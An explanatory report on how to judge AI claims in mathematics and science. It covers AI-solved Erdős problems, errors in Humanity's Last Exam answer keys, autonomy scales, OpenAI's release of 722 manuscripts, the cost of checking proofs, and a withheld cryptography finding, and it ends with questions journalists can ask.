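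Formal proofs have become faster to write. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on packing balls, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, AI wrote the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines long, in 11 days. An official Lean benchmark accordingly has people review each new problem statement and a program check the solutions.

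Terence Tao keeps a public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems but warns readers not to treat it as a scoreboard. The problems differ enormously in difficulty, and many of the easier ones have received little attention, so the number solved is not very informative. He also mentions overlooked solutions, faulty wording and unreported failures, and adds that even a good proof may lack the context and insight that would make it useful to other mathematicians. Howlett reports that by February 2026 AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column, but mostly by finding existing solutions.

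### Experiments and exam answers

Experimentalists know things that are never published. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, give examples from the search for solid materials to replace the liquid in batteries. Someone who has worked with these materials may recognise that a high conductivity reading comes from the shape of the sample rather than the material. They may also know that several groups have tried a family of compounds and quietly given up.

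Experts can be wrong too, especially about surprises. When Dan Shechtman saw a crystal pattern in 1982 that was impossible according to textbooks, other scientists were hostile for years. He won the Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2011. Asking several AI models instead will probably help less than it might seem, because the models are not independent. In an experiment by Bisht and colleagues, 12 leading models from four providers tended to converge on similar hypotheses.

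Benchmarks also need experts to write the answer key. In January 2025 the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that now numbers 2,500. That July FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI agents for science, reviewed the chemistry and biology questions without images, a little over 300. One of its agents first searched the literature, then human experts judged 150 questions with the help of its findings.

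| Experts' verdict on the official answer | Share of the 150 questions |
|---|---|
| Published research supports it | 51.3% |
| It depends on assumptions or opinion | 19.3% |
| Published research contradicts it | 29.3% |

One question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the official answer is oganesson. By then physicists had made at most a few atoms of it, each lasting less than a millisecond. Calculations suggest it would be solid and fairly reactive, so it may be neither a gas nor noble. A chemist would object to the official answer, though a general reader would probably accept it.

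FutureHouse blamed the way the exam was made. Contributors had to submit questions that leading AI models got wrong, and reviewers did not have to check an explanation fully if that would take more than five minutes. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and the models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly. Removing every question that the models got right leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so this filter alone raises the share of faulty questions from 5% to 21%.

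In their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the exam's makers found that experts disagreed with the answers about 18% of the time. They wrote that such disagreement is common in difficult expert-level tests, and they started a version that they keep revising. FutureHouse's figure is also uncertain. Its sample of 150 gives a 95% range of roughly 22% to 37%, and the two reviews covered different questions and defined errors differently. FutureHouse also promotes AI agents that check literature, so it had some interest in finding mistakes.

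Either figure makes small differences between high scores in chemistry and biology meaningless. If 29% of the answer keys were wrong, a chemist who answered every question correctly would score only about 71%. The effect on the whole exam is much smaller, since about 90 wrong keys in this group would affect less than 4% of all the questions.

### Scales for autonomy and significance

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) proposes labelling each AI result with a letter for the AI's share of the work and a number for the result's mathematical significance. The paper is by Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who ran the study of 700 Erdős problems.

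| Autonomy | Significance |
|---|---|
| H: mainly human, with secondary help from AI | 0: negligible novelty |
| C: substantial contributions from both | 1: minor novelty |
| A: essentially autonomous | 2: publishable research |
| | 3: major advance |
| | 4: landmark breakthrough |

DeepMind's mathematicians rated a paper by their agent Aletheia on "eigenweights", certain constants in number theory, as A2, and a joint human-AI paper on networks as C2. They claimed no results at levels 3 or 4, which was appropriate in February 2026, though some results since then clearly belong there. Their scale differs from Epoch AI's grades because they used it to rate their own company's results after the fact.

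They also want each paper to include a "human-AI interaction card" that shows the important prompts and the model's answers. Outsiders can't check the letter without something like this. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the eigenweights research as "completed entirely independently by Aletheia", but also notes that the research team gave it the task, and choosing a question that is interesting and within reach is a large part of research. For OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, people moved thousands of agents between problems and passed insights among them. A grader could reasonably give that an A or a C, and would need the logs to decide.

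Other mathematicians have also called for disclosure. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* makes recommendations for researchers, institutions, government and industry. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, one of the most important is to disclose the use of AI in research.

### The mathematicians advising OpenAI

On September 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that a model it began training on August 28 had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company said it was working with outside mathematicians on how to release the results. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says the pace surprised even the company's own mathematicians.

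The group, AGMAI, has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Martin Hairer. OpenAI had approached some of them about an advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead and invited others to join. Members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) wrote that the members had signed nothing limiting what they can say, apart from confidentiality requirements. He accepted that nine people can't represent all mathematicians, and that companies may ignore their advice and would try to spin it. But he had helped write a protest against the companies' behaviour that nearly 8,000 mathematicians endorsed, and he thought it would be hypocritical to refuse to talk when one of the companies asked how to do better.

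AGMAI collected more than 600 replies from mathematicians and published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on September 29. The group first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. The rest of the advice is for companies that do so anyway. If nobody yet understands a proof, the company should search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if its model found them independently. It should also rewrite the proof in ordinary mathematical style.

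OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later and said it had drawn on this advice. The table compares some of the recommendations with what OpenAI, Leech and colleagues, and the news site Signal Desk (*‘Pure insanity’*, 2026) report about the release.

| Recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Name the model | Did not name it |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Did so for ten results |
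| Give the time and estimated cost for every result | Gave an average |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how people chose the problems | Gave the number of attempts, but no full list of problems |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own repository on GitHub and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Fund work on human understanding, with existing non-profits deciding how to spend the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

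OpenAI had only a week to reorganise a large release, and it disclosed more than it had before. But it did not publish the prompts or name the model, which would have taken little time. Outsiders need those details to better judge how much the AI did, and OpenAI could still publish them.

### The cost of checking

OpenAI wrote in February, when describing its answers to the First Proof problems, that the correctness of research-level proofs "is hard to establish without expert review". It had at first thought its answer to the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after the organisers and other mathematicians examined it.

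First Proof had only ten problems, but the 11 mathematicians who set them struggled with the number of attempted answers. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, said that a model would come up with a solution 90% of the time and "sound confident about it". Models have improved greatly since, but someone still has to check the answers. If a specialist needed two weeks to check each of the 372 families of results in OpenAI's October release, the total would be about 14 years of full-time work. The real figure could be much higher or lower, and each family needs a checker who knows that topic.

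Signal Desk, citing The Verge, reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said mathematicians can read work that may be wrong, wait for someone else to read it, or wait for a formal proof. Brendan Hassett of Brown University found that the write-up he knew best made little sense on a quick read, and poor writing leaves readers to do work the company could have done. Some researchers also said that the release had wiped out colleagues' grant proposals, so the people best qualified to check the work may have just lost their own projects.

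Mathematicians disagree about whether the release was worthwhile despite this drawback. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) rejects OpenAI's claim that the release advances the subject, urges mathematicians to stop working with the company, and states that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, finds that sentence absurd and imagines the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught genius Ramanujan who had requested his identities. Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians could do new things with the ideas in all 372 results once they understood them. Both sides want human understanding to stay at the centre of mathematics, and Aaronson also wants the companies held to account, but they disagree about whether a correct proof has value before anyone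 understands it.

A similar argument applies to computer checking. One project aims to put all known mathematics into formal code, which would spare human checkers much of the work. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support the goal but are "deeply concerned" by calls to do it as fast as possible, and think a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage. New formal statements rest on old definitions, so a bad definition in a shared library could affect everything built on it.

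### When the method is secret

Companies sometimes have a good reason not to let outsiders check a claim. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They wrote that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before publishing the statement. They did not name the algorithms or describe the methods, since doing so could help attackers. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

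According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but saw no immediate threat. This is much better evidence than the companies' word alone, because the agency employs people who can judge such work and does not sell AI models. But the US government had briefed the agency, and the public doesn't know whether the agency's experts worked through the mathematics themselves.

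The confirmation covers correctness and novelty, but readers can't judge how important the weaknesses are without knowing which algorithms are involved and how much easier an attack becomes. Cryptographers call an algorithm weakened if an attack takes less work than it should, even when that work is still far beyond any computer. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (Bloomingbit, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that banks rely on. Outsiders also can't tell whether the companies found the same weakness. If they did, each finding would be a check on the other. Only the companies have the logs that would show how much of the work the AI did.

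The organisations' actions are also informative. Both companies brought forward their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027, and three days before the statement the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up theirs. Such changes are expensive, so these organisations evidently take the findings seriously. But they had planned to switch eventually anyway, so their actions are weaker evidence of how serious the weaknesses are.

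Companies can offer some proof without revealing a method. If a company could break a cipher outright, outsiders could test it, for example by giving it a message to decrypt, and check the answer. This wouldn't work if the company had only found a weakness that makes an attack easier but still impractical. In that case, it could publish a digital fingerprint of its paper, a short code calculated from the text. When the paper comes out, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This would confirm the date and wording of the claim, but not whether it is right.

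### Questions for a non-expert

Most of these questions need no technical knowledge, and a journalist can put them directly to the company.

- What is the exact result, including phrases such as "in this setting", and does the headline still fit it?
- Who outside the company has checked it, and did they see the full proof or data, or only a briefing?
- If a computer checked the proof, who compared the formal statement with the original problem?
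- Who says that the result is new, and have they worked on this exact topic?
- Had anyone tried hard to solve the problem before, and did anyone rate its importance before the AI solved it?
- How many problems, designs or runs did the company try, and who chose them?
- What did the company compare its system with, and would a competitor accept that comparison as fair?
- Who chose the question, steered the work and wrote the paper, and can outsiders see the logs?
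- For a laboratory result, has anyone shown what the thing does, or only that it exists?
- If the company is keeping something secret, what is the reason, who has seen it, and when will the rest of us?
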